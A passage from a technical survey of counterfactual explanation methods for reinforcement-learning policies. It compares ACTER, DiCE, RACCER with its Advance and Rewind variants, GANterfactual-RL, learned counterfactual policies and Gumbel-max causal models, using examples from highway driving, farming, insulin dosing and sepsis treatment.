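A low diversity score can mean that a failure has only one real remedy, or that the search missed the others. The first explanation is plausible for the farm, because two of the simpler methods prevented at least 90% of the plant deaths by changing a single action. But many of the watering changes in ACTER's farm alternatives were probably unnecessary, and these changes may account for most of the little diversity ACTER had.

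A developer can check this by restoring the changed actions to their original values one at a time and rerunning the simulation in the same weather. If the plant still survives, the change was unnecessary. Mothilal and colleagues similarly undo small changes to a person's data as long as the model's decision stays favourable. If two farm alternatives reduce to "harvest on day 7", they are the same remedy. On the highway, the developer should also check that undoing a change does not lower certainty, because the second braking step in c3 may be unnecessary in the original traffic but useful in other traffic.

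Next, the developer can forbid the known remedy, such as an earlier harvest, and search again. If the new search finds a watering schedule that saves the plant, the first search missed a real alternative. If repeated searches find nothing, there is probably only one remedy. To find out for certain on a sample of highway crashes, the developer can search exhaustively and group the valid action lists by manoeuvre. If lane changes often work but ACTER rarely returns them, the search or its selection rule is at fault.

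### The price of diversity

Mothilal and colleagues build diversity into the search itself. Their algorithm, DiCE, generates a set of counterfactuals for an ordinary prediction model by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)} .$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of counterfactuals, $x$ is the original case, and the loss is high when a counterfactual fails to change the decision. The determinant $\det(K)$ is larger when the counterfactuals are more varied. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 for identical examples and 0.49 for a distance of 0.4. Near-duplicates lower it sharply. For example, adding c3 to the set of c1 and c6 doubles ACTER's total from 0.4 to 0.8 but reduces the determinant from 0.49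 to 0.09. Since the determinant never rises when a set grows, it is useful only for comparing sets of the same size.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail. With ten counterfactuals per case, DiCE's were up to eleven times as diverse on continuous features as those from the simpler methods, but they were further from the original case. On categorical features, proximity fell by at most about 30%. But on two datasets DiCE beat an earlier method for linear models on both diversity and proximity, so a better search can sometimes improve both. DiCE remains a reference point for more recent work such as *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026).

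For lists of actions, the trade-off follows from the way ACTER measures distance. Two alternatives can differ only at steps where at least one of them departs from the failing run, so

$$\mathrm{Dist}(A^*_i, A^*_j) \le P(A^*_i) + P(A^*_j).$$

Two alternatives that each change one action out of five can therefore be at most 0.4 apart, so a search that rewards larger distances has to change more actions. Alternatives can use different manoeuvres without changing more actions, since c2 and r4 each change only one.

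### Choosing two or three to show

Some methods, such as Refoyo and Luengo's *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) for time series, let users explore the whole Pareto front and choose for themselves. That may work for a developer investigating one crash, but not for someone reviewing hundreds. Laugel and colleagues warn that asking for more examples often produces redundant ones. In a user study of a RACCER algorithm, Gajcin showed participants two counterfactuals per state to limit mental effort.

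A developer could choose what to show as follows:

1. Collect every valid candidate from the whole search, including dominated ones, and remove unnecessary changes.
2. Estimate certainty again with new random numbers and drop candidates below a minimum, such as 0.70.
3. Group the rest by manoeuvre.
4. Take the candidate with the fewest changes from each group, and the one with the higher certainty if there is a tie.
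5. If there are more than three groups, keep the three with the most certain candidates.
6. If there is room left, add a second candidate from a group only if it offers a clearly different trade-off, such as at least 0.10 more certainty for one extra change.

In the invented run, the minimum certainty rules out c1 and r5. The next picks are c2 from the braking group and r4 from the lane-change group. There is room for a third, and c3 qualifies because one more braking step raises its certainty by 0.15 over c2. The developer would see three options: brake at step 4 (75%), move right at step 4 (72%), or brake at steps 4 and 5 (90%). If only one remedy passes these steps, it is better to show it alone than to add a near-copy that falsely suggests a choice.

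## Tree search, learned policies and generated states

ACTER explains an outcome, but most of the related methods that work with a simulator or a collection of states explain a decision. Suppose the policy accelerated towards the lorry shortly before the crash. ACTER might find that braking then would have prevented the collision. RACCER looks for a nearby situation in which the policy itself would have braked, such as one with the lorry ten metres closer.

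A developer can use ACTER to identify the action that would have helped, then use RACCER to find what would have had to be different for the policy to choose that action. If the policy brakes only when the lorry is ten metres closer, it probably brakes too late in general.

### How RACCER scores a path

Gajcin and Dusparic introduced RACCER in 2023. The user supplies a state $x$ and a target action $a'$, such as braking. RACCER searches for a sequence of actions that leads from $x$ to a state $x'$ in which the policy chooses $a'$. It needs a simulator that can restart from $x$, the policy's choice in any state, and an estimate of how likely the policy is to take each action. It scores each path in three ways:

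- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the path, $R$. Fewer is better.
- **Fidelity** is the probability that the policy would take these actions itself. For a path $a_1, \ldots, a_R$ through states $x_1, \ldots, x_R$, it is $\Phi = \prod_i P(a_i \mid x_i)$.
- **Certainty** is the share $\hat q$ of simulations of the path that end in a state where the policy chooses $a'$. In ACTER, the corresponding share counts runs that avoid the failure.

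Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate fidelity with an agent that must pick up a red or a blue key before opening a door. The agent has no key yet, and the user asks why it did not go to the door. The answer "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is true but misleading if the policy nearly always picks up the blue one.

RACCER combines the scores into one loss, where lower is better:

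$$L = \alpha \frac{R}{k} + \beta\,(1 - \Phi) + \gamma\,(1 - \hat q),$$

with $k$ the longest path allowed. Suppose $k = 5$ and all three weights are 1. A path with one action that the policy would take 30% of the time, and that leads to braking in 8 of 10 simulations, has a loss of 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.1. A path with two actions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, that leads to braking in 9 of 10 simulations has a loss of 0.4 + 0.58 + 0.1 = 1.08 and narrowly wins.

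Many policies, including the ones in these experiments, always take the action with the highest $Q$ value (the return the agent expects from an action), so they don't provide action probabilities. RACCER turns the $Q$ values into probabilities with the softmax function, $P(a \mid x) = e^{Q(x,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}$. The result depends on the scale of the reward. If the five $Q$ values are 10.0, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6, the best action gets a probability of 0.24. If the developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the policy can behave exactly as before, but the best action now gets 0.64. For a path that follows the policy perfectly for five steps, with these $Q$ values at each step, the change raises fidelity from less than 0.001 to 0.10. Fidelity can therefore rank paths within a task, but comparing its values between tasks means little.

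### Growing the tree

RACCER builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of iterations, 300 in the experiments:

1. **Start** with a tree that contains only the state $x$.
2. **Select** a node at the edge of the tree by following the most promising branches down from $x$.
3. **Expand** it by simulating every available action. Since chance can lead from one action to several states, a hidden node below each action holds the sampled results.
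4. **Score** each new state by simulating the whole path from $x$ ten times and computing $L$.
5. **Pass the scores back up**, so that each branch carries the average value of the states below it.
6. **Finish** by discarding all states in which the policy does not choose $a'$ and returning the remaining one with the lowest $L$.

In step 2, RACCER uses a standard rule called UCT (Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees). At node $n$ it follows the action

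$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ Q(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\},$$

where $Q(n,a)$ is the average value of the branch, $N(n)$ the number of visits to the node, $N(n,a)$ the number of times the search took that branch, and $C$ a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times, $C$ is 1, and a branch's value is the negative of its average loss. Braking has an average value of −0.9 after 12 tries and moving right −1.2 after 3 tries. The rule gives braking −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 and moving right −1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, so the search explores moving right next, although braking has looked better so far.

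The published description has the signs mixed up. It uses $L$ itself as the value. UCT favors the highest values, so the search would favor the worst paths. The 2023 paper lists all three weights as −1, which would fix the UCT rule but make the final step return the worst candidate. The program presumably uses the correct sign in each place.

The search is slow because it simulates the whole path ten times for every new node. On the highway, 300 iterations with five actions each produce 1,500 nodes. If the average path has four actions, that makes 60,000 simulated steps, or about an hour at the speed Gajcin measured. Gajcin reports that one explanation could take up to an hour on both the highway and the farm, and therefore did not run the tree search on either task. The farm figure is harder to explain, because the same calculation gives just over two minutes there.

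### Asking for a decision the policy never makes

In the 2023 experiments, RACCER found a counterfactual for 75% of questions in a small grid world, where the agent has to shoot a dragon, and for 81% in Frozen Lake, where it has to cross a partly icy grid. Many of the remaining questions had no answer. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, a well-trained agent never needs to move left, so it doesn't choose that action in any reachable state. Gajcin and Dusparic classified 80 of the 123 unanswered grid-world questions and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake as unanswerable. By that count, RACCER missed an existing counterfactual for 43 of the 500 grid-world questions and 5 of the 400 in Frozen Lake.

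Failure to find a counterfactual can be useful for debugging. If RACCER can't find any reachable state in which a driving policy brakes, the policy may never have learned to brake. But the developer would first have to rule out that the search missed such a state, for instance by checking whether the policy brakes in a large sample of ordinary runs.

### Advance and Rewind

Besides being slow, the tree search searches only over future actions and returns a single answer that depends on the weights. The two later variants in Gajcin's 2025 thesis, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace the tree with NSGA-II and treat distance, fidelity and certainty as separate objectives. Both still require the policy to choose $a'$ in the final state.

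A user might ask why the car is accelerating and not braking. Advance looks at future actions and might produce the explanation "If the car moves into the right lane, it will come up behind a lorry, and the policy will brake." Rewind changes past actions and might produce "If the car had accelerated two steps ago, it would now be close to the lorry, and the policy would brake."

The thesis also changes fidelity from a product of probabilities to an average, so a path no longer scores badly just for being long. The printed formula averages over simulated runs but only adds up the probabilities within each run, so five actions with a probability of 0.9 each would score 4.5. Gajcin states that fidelity lies between 0 and 1, so the program probably also divides by the number of actions.

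Both variants store every state they reach in which the policy chooses $a'$, even if that state came up in only one of ten simulations. The stored state inherits the scores of its action sequence, including certainty. A certainty of 0.8 therefore means that the policy would choose $a'$ in 80% of runs, not that all those runs would reach the state shown to the user. In highway driving, for example, the car might brake for a different vehicle in some of them.

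Fidelity would need some care in a search for ways to avoid failure, because the policy's own actions led to the crash. A high-fidelity alternative is one that the policy almost chose, so it might be easy to teach with a little more training, but it isn't necessarily a better way to avoid the crash.

### Generating the altered state directly

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to produce the altered state instead of searching for a path. In an example from the video game Pacman, the agent takes a detour to a pill, and it is unclear whether it is avoiding a ghost or has missed the shortest route. The network produces a similar picture without the ghost, in which the agent takes the direct route, suggesting that the ghost was the reason for the detour.

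The method treats the problem like translating pictures of horses into pictures of zebras while leaving the background alone. All states in which the policy chooses the same action form one group, and a generator $G(s, a')$ translates a state $s$ into the group for $a'$. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real states from generated ones and to predict which action the policy takes in a state. Training pushes the generator towards states that look real to the discriminator and that it assigns to $a'$. To keep unrelated details unchanged, training also penalises the difference

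$$\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1 ,$$

which is small if translating the state to $a'$ and back to the original action $a$ restores the original.

To collect training data, Huber and colleagues run the policy with 20% random actions so that it visits more varied states. They leave out the states in which the action was random, remove duplicates and balance the number of examples per action. After training, the method needs neither a simulator nor access to the policy's inner workings. But states just before a crash are rare in ordinary driving data, so the generator may have trained on few examples of the situations a developer most wants to understand.

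Training does not check whether a generated state obeys the rules of the environment, and the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the policy's action, not from the policy itself. In the 2023 comparison by Gajcin and Dusparic, the policy chose the target action in only 58% of the generated grid-world states and 46% of those for Frozen Lake. The thesis kept only states in which the policy chose the target action, and of these, 32% of the grid-world states and half of the farm states were realistic. Gajcin also used a genetic algorithm to search for actions leading from the original state to the generated one in the two grid tasks, and found them in fewer than 5% of cases.

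All the generated highway states counted as realistic, but the test required only that every number lie between 0 and 1, so a state with two cars in the same place would have passed. The farm test checked only that the minimum, average and maximum temperatures were in the right order. The share of impossible states may therefore be higher than reported in both tasks. Advance and Rewind avoid this problem because they take every state from the simulator.

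### Results on the highway and the farm

The thesis compared the methods on decisions by fully trained policies, with a window of five actions, a population of 24 and 25 generations for the two NSGA-II variants:

| Task | Method | Success rate | Seconds per question | Actions needed | Fidelity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Rewind | 100% | 452 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Highway | Advance | 100% | 497 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
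| Highway | GANterfactual-RL | 66% | 0.0004 | – | – | – |
| Farm | Rewind | 35% | 84 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Farm | Advance | 32% | 99 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Farm | GANterfactual-RL | 26% | 0.0003 | – | – | – |

The actions-needed column shows Gajcin's temporal distance, converted from a share of the five-step window to a number of actions. The times for GANterfactual-RL exclude training, which can take several hours.

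On the highway, changing one or two actions was usually enough to change the policy's decision, and the change was fairly reliable. ACTER's 89% success rate on the same simulator is for a harder task, because ACTER has to prevent a failure and not just change a decision. The low success rate on the farm may again be partly due to questions that have no answer. Gajcin suspects that the larger number of actions made suitable states rarer. If a policy never applies exactly three litres of water, for example, no question about three litres can be answered.

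On the two grid tasks, where Gajcin could run all the methods, the tree search took about seven to eight times as long as the evolutionary variants. It found answers about as often as Advance and somewhat more often than Rewind, with similar certainty to both. The tree search returned one answer per question, while the evolutionary variants returned between 3 and 10.

### A hundred decisions in a bike-sharing system

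Gajcin's thesis also includes tests of the methods on the bike-sharing simulation, in which a policy has 250 possible actions and moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. Gajcin drew each target action at random from the four that the policy used most. Advance and Rewind always found an answer, but every answer took the full five actions, and certainty was 0.00.

In 2026, Gajcin and colleagues repeated the comparison with EARL, their explanation library. They used the 100 of 306 states with the largest difference between the best and the worst action. This time they accepted any change of decision.

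| | Tree search | Advance | Rewind | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training time | none | none | none | 50,000 s |
| Time per explanation | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s | 0.0007 s |
| Plausible states | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Share of features changed | 31% | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| Explanations per state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The training time amounts to about 14 hours, although the paper's text gives 16. A state counts as plausible if no station's stock of bikes, number of bikes lent out or shortage exceeds its capacity.

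The 99% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because sending seven bikes instead of six counts as a different decision. An explanation based on such a small difference would tell an operator very little. A fairer test would require a different pair of stations or a clearly different number of bikes.

Gajcin and colleagues do not report certainty or the number of actions, so we can't tell whether the two weaknesses from the thesis remain. It is also unclear why the evolutionary variants returned only one explanation per state. The thesis attributed the same result to the rarity of suitable states, but such states should be common when any other action is acceptable. Perhaps one short and reliable path often dominated all the others.

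The choice between searching and generating depends on how many explanations the developer needs. At 35 seconds each, Advance could produce about 1,400 explanations in the time it takes to train the generative model, and Rewind about 700. Beyond those numbers, the generative model takes less total time, but retraining the policy changes its decisions and may require training the generator again. Implausible states are easy to filter out if someone has written down the rules. At 82% plausibility, filtering would remove about one explanation in five.

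### Learning a policy that produces the alternatives

When actions are continuous, such as insulin doses, a search can't list them all. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* trains a second policy to produce the alternatives. For an observed run $\tau$ with total reward $G(\tau)$, the aim is to find a run $\tau'$ from the same starting state that solves

$$\min_{\tau'} D(\tau, \tau') \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\tau') > G(\tau),$$

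where $D$ adds up the changes in the actions, each relative to the size of the original action. The paper replaces the strict condition with a trade-off that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle:

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau'(\mu)) - \lambda\, D(\tau, \tau'(\mu))\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the new policy, $\tau'(\mu)$ is the run it produces, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the original actions. The original aim was to find the single best run that $\mu$ can produce, but the paper optimises the average instead because it is easier. The average is arguably the better goal for a patient, since it favours doses that work reliably.

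The trade-off no longer guarantees an improvement. In the paper's insulin example, the best alternative raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, it scores 13.7 − 1.13 = 12.57, which is lower than the 12.8 for leaving the treatment unchanged. The alternative scores higher only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.8. A developer should therefore try several values of $\lambda$ and discard any run that does not beat the original.

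The paper trains $\mu$ with TD3, an established algorithm for continuous actions. One network, the actor, chooses the doses, and two others, the critics, estimate how much reward will follow. TD3 relies on the lower of the two estimates to avoid excessive optimism. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an observed run and return the simulator to its starting state.
2. Let the actor produce several alternative runs, with some random variation in the doses.
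3. Subtract $\lambda D$ from the reward at the last step of each run.
4. Store the results, update the critics with a random batch of them, and update the actor less often.

Applying the penalty for all the changes at the end makes learning harder, because the critics must infer which doses caused it. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by the paper's first author, lists this sparse signal as a limitation. It seems the program could fix this simply by subtracting each dose's share immediately, which wouldn't change the total because $D$ is a sum over steps.

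A second problem is that the actor, as described, receives only the current state, not the original dose. If two observed runs pass through the same state with different doses, the actor has to give the same alternative for both, even though staying close to each original dose would require different ones. Adding the original dose to the actor's input would solve this.

In the paper, the simulator applies a fixed dose whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL and returns control to the actor only once glucose has risen again. The learner therefore never encounters those states, and the rule holds exactly without having to be learned through penalties.

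### Nine runs out of eighteen

The experiments used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with a dose every three minutes for an hour, and LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. For each test run, the learned policy produced ten alternatives, and the method succeeded if at least one had a higher reward than the original. The comparison method ran the original policy again. The percentages below are averages over seven repetitions.

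| Task | Learned policy | Learned policy with a fixed action in some states | Original policy run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, one patient | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| Insulin, three patients | 44% | 48% | 39% |
| Landing, one gravity setting | 81% | 31% | 61% |
| Landing, three gravity settings | 82% | 42% | 50% |

The learned policy did better than the original in every row, but the margins on insulin are small. Out of 18 test runs, 53% is between nine and ten runs and 44% is eight. The landing results come from 12 test runs and show a larger gain of about two to four runs. The fixed action made landing much harder, probably because it switched the engines off whenever the craft's sideways speed was low.

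Rerunning the original policy produced a better outcome for 44% of the insulin runs for the single patient. Some of this may be luck, since the formulation draws new chance events for each alternative and an unlucky run is easy to beat. Taking the best of ten attempts makes a lucky improvement more likely. To find out whether the doses made the difference, the developer would have to replay them under the chance events of the original run, as in ACTER's validity test.

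The paper also compares how much reward the learned policy and the rerun gain relative to the size of their changes. The learned policy did better in 67% of comparable cases with one patient and 86% with three. In the landing task, it did better in 94% of cases with three gravity settings but only 38% with one, where the rerun often made smaller changes and gained more reward relative to them. These results support the method more for finding better runs than for finding ones close to the original.

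### Which method to use

For a crash, the question ACTER addresses is normally the right one to start with, though a complete search may be able to answer it instead if the window is short and there are few actions. Rewind is a useful second step when the developer wants to know why the policy did not take the action that would have helped.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | When to choose it |
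|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, as in ACTER | Which other actions would have avoided the failure? | A simulator that can restart before the failure, and a definition of failure | Explaining failures, with several trade-offs to choose from |
| RACCER tree search | Which next actions would lead the policy to choose $a'$? | A restartable simulator, action probabilities and weights for the scores | Fast simulators with few actions, when one nearby answer is enough |
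| RACCER-Advance | The same question, with several possible answers | A restartable simulator and action probabilities | Slower simulators, or when the right weights are unclear |
| RACCER-Rewind | Which past actions would have led the policy to choose $a'$? | The same, plus the steps before the decision | Finding out why the policy did not brake |
| GANterfactual-RL | What similar state would make the policy choose $a'$? | Many states labelled with the policy's actions, hours of training and a filter for impossible states | Thousands of questions about one finished policy |
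| Learned counterfactual policy | Which actions would have earned more reward? | A restartable simulator, a set of similar runs and time for training | Continuous actions and many runs to explain |

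## Computing the smallest change from a transition model or recorded data

After a patient dies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors may want to know whether different treatment would have prevented the death. ACTER can't be used to answer this because it requires restarting the run, and a patient's treatment can't be rerun. Courts face the same question in malpractice cases. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have occurred without the substandard care.

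Researchers usually have records of earlier patients rather than a simulator. They can use these records to estimate transition probabilities, for example that patients in a certain condition survive 60% of the time on a certain dose. These probabilities are enough to estimate certainty but not validity, which depends on the chance events of this particular run, including everything about the patient that the records leave out.

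In the structural causal model $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, the noise $u_t$ now stands for all these unrecorded influences. The calculation has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Infer the noise.** Work out which values of $u_t$ are compatible with what happened.
2. **Change the action.** Replace $a_t$ with the alternative and leave the noise alone.
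3. **Predict.** Compute the next state from the new action and the inferred noise, and continue in the same way to the end of the run.

The first step is unnecessary if the simulator stored its random numbers. It is the hardest step when only recorded data are available, because the data do not determine the equation $f$.

### Two causal models that fit the same data

Suppose 60% of patients survive on a standard dose and 80% on a high dose. One patient received the standard dose and died. Every patient belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would survive on each dose. The two causal models below differ in how common these types are.

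| Type of patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Survives on either dose | 60% | 40% |
| Survives only on the standard dose | 0% | 20% |
| Survives only on the high dose | 20% | 40% |
| Dies on either dose | 20% | 0% |

Both models give 60% survival on the standard dose and 80% on the high dose. The patient who died must belong to one of the last two types. In model A these are equally common, so the probability that the high dose would have saved the patient is 50%. In model B it is 100%. Even a large randomised trial can't distinguish the models, because nobody can give the same patient both doses in the same circumstances. Statisticians call this probability non-identifiable.

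Model A satisfies monotonicity, which here means that the high dose never kills a patient whom the standard dose would have saved. Under this assumption, the answer is 50%. Oberst and Sontag describe the assumption as plausible but untestable. It may well be false for a drug with dangerous side effects.

The same problem can arise inside a simulator. Suppose a program chooses a driver's next action by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and looking it up in a list of four outcomes, each covering a range as wide as its probability. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, the outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the original action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the alternative. The second outcome occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the alternative action, the same number gives the third outcome, but it would give the fourth if the programmer had listed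 the fourth before the third. An alternative can therefore be valid in one simulator and invalid in another with identical probabilities, even though its certainty is the same in both.

### Gumbel-max models

The switch to the third outcome is strange, because the alternative action made that outcome less likely and left the second, which had occurred, as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the original action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If $i$ occurred, another outcome $j$ can replace it only if

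$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i} .$$

In the example, the ratio is 1 for the second outcome, 0.83 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth, so only the fourth can replace the second.

The condition alone does not fix how likely the replacement is. For that, Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies it:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\,\{\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + g_s\}.$$

Each possible next state $s$ receives a random bonus $g_s$, which is added to the log of its transition probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. The bonuses come from the Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with exactly its transition probability. To compute a counterfactual, the program draws many sets of bonuses that produce the observed state under the original action, then checks which state each set produces under the alternative action. In the four-outcome example, the second outcome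 occurs again with a probability of 77% and the fourth replaces it with a probability of 23%. For the two doses, the counterfactual probability is 50%, as in model A.

Many later studies adopted Gumbel-max, but other models also fit the data, and Gumbel-max can give odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a step with three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, in which the second occurred. From a different state, the probabilities would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max raises the last of these from 0.6 to 0.65, even though the first and third outcomes were equally likely in the observed step and neither occurred.

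Errors in the transition probabilities can do more damage. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients and trained a new policy on records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. The new policy was worse than the one that had produced the records, but standard evaluation methods and the Gumbel-max counterfactuals both indicated that it was better.

The counterfactuals at least showed which patients the new policy would supposedly have saved. About 10% of all patients had died in the records but mostly went home in the counterfactual runs. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which a doctor reading the chart would notice. The counterfactuals helped find the fault in the policy, but they were wrong as explanations of why those patients died.

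### At most K changed actions

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-max model to explain whole runs. They look for the highest expected reward obtainable by changing at most $K$ of the recorded actions. They first use the model to compute, for every step $t$, the probability $\tilde P_t(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, given what happened at that step in the recorded run.

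Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting from state $s$ with $c$ changes still available. At each step the choice is either to repeat the recorded action $a_t$ or to use up one change:

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\begin{cases} R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a_t)\, h(s',r-1,c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq a_t}\big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c-1)\big]. \end{cases}$$

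When $c = 0$, only the first line applies.

Suppose two days of treatment remain and only one more dose can be changed. Repeating the recorded dose today gives a reward of 2 and leaves the change available for tomorrow, when the best expected reward is 5. Changing today's dose gives 3, but tomorrow's dose must then be the recorded one, which gives 3 on average. The totals are 7 and 6, so it is better to repeat the recorded dose today.

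The method always finds the optimum for the model it is given. The number of operations grows as $n^2 m T K$ for $n$ states, $m$ actions, $T$ steps and at most $K$ changes. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, this product is 16,500. Trying every action sequence with at most three changes would require evaluating about 1.16 million sequences.

The recorded run only partly determines the noise, so the best second change may depend on how the patient responds to the first. The result is therefore a policy, and simulating it several times gives a set of possible action lists.

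Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients with depression who had attended 10 to 20 weekly therapy sessions. The state was symptom severity on a five-point scale, and the action was the theme of the session. Changing the themes of three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists had chosen well.

For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The method replaced some sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the depression was getting worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because questioning negative thoughts is hard when symptoms are severe. The data average at most about 25 transitions per combination of severity and theme, so the estimated effect of any one theme is uncertain,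 but the method treats these estimates as exact.

### Continuous states

Blood pressure and the distance to a lorry take continuous values, so a table with one row per state no longer works. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use models in which a recorded step reveals the noise exactly. For sepsis treatment they assume

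$$s_{t+1} = \bar s(s_t, a_t) + \phi(s_t, a_t)\, u_t ,$$

where neural networks supply the expected next state $\bar s$ and the scale $\phi$ of the deviations from it. Suppose the model expected a blood pressure of 70 with a scale of 2, and the recorded value was 66. The noise was then −2. If the model expects 80 with a scale of 3 under another dose, the patient would have had a blood pressure of 80 − 6 = 74.

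Within this family of models, the data now determine a single value for the counterfactual. But choosing the family is again an assumption about causes. If the scale is positive, the assumption implies that a patient who did worse than expected on one dose would also have done worse than expected on any other.

Finding the best list of actions is harder than before. Every list leads to its own states, so the program can't reuse results from a table, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case without the running time growing explosively. To make the search practical, they assume Lipschitz continuity:

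$$\lVert f(s,a,u) - f(s',a,u) \rVert \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert ,$$

with a similar condition for the reward. In words, two similar patients who get the same treatment and have the same luck remain similar. An upper limit on the reward obtainable from one state therefore gives an upper limit for the states around it.

The program computes such limits for the states in the recorded run and in some 2,000 random variations of it. The search uses A*, an algorithm for finding the best path. It always extends the partial list of actions with the highest sum of the reward so far and the upper limit on the reward that can follow. Because the limits are never too low, the first complete list it selects is the best one. With 12 steps, 25 possible actions and three changes, there are more than three million lists, but the search took as much work as searching a full tree with about 7,400 endings.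 In the worst case, it is as slow as trying every list.

This method would need adapting for car crashes. A centimetre can separate a near miss from a collision, so a fixed crash penalty makes the reward jump between two almost identical states, which violates the Lipschitz condition. A penalty that grows gradually as the gap closes would satisfy it.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on records of 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The actions were combinations of five levels of intravenous fluids and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the reward was the negative of an organ-failure score. The median improvement with three changes was only 5%. The improvement was at least 15% for 176 patients, about 1% of the total, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend that experts examine such cases.

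The experts would have reason to be sceptical. A search through millions of lists favours those for which the model is too optimistic. The method also assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affected both the treatment and the outcome. But doctors often treat more aggressively when they can see that a patient is getting worse, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful in the records.

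### Changing the policy or the problem

Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest change to a policy that keeps the probability of an undesired outcome below a chosen limit. They don't start from a particular failing run, so they need only transition probabilities and don't have to infer any noise. This avoids the non-identifiability problem, but the result explains why the policy fails too often, not why it failed on one occasion.

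In one example, a customer applies for a loan. If the bank asks for changes to the application, the customer gives up 70% of the time and resubmits it 30% of the time. Overall, the customer has a 41.1% chance of ending up without a loan. The smallest change that brings this below 20% is to reduce how often the customer gives up at that point from 70% to 14%. This isn't practical advice for a customer, but the optimiser makes no further change once the limit is met. Always resubmitting would lower the chance of ending up without a loan to 14.5%.

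Kobialka and colleagues measure the size of a change by adding together the number of states in which the policy changes, the average change in its action probabilities and the largest change in any state. The optimisation problem is hard because it multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown probabilities of failure. The solver took about a second for models of bank loan procedures. For models built from half or more of a music-streaming dataset, it ran out of time whenever the limit was between about 0.17 and 0.33, the difficult middle range.

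When no change of behaviour would prevent a failure, the explanation can be a change to the problem itself. In a delivery example from *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, no plan works because the driver starts at a coffee shop and cannot get to the truck. The explanation is that the driver should have started at the depot. Similarly, if no list of actions in the window would have avoided a crash, a developer could look for the smallest increase in the starting distance that would have made it avoidable.

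### Bounds over all compatible causal models

Instead of choosing one causal model, Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability that any compatible model allows. Earlier exact methods required an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues prove that for Markov decision processes it reduces to short formulas. Suppose an outcome with probability $q$ occurred, and a different outcome has probability $p'$ under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability $\tilde p$ of that different outcome satisfies

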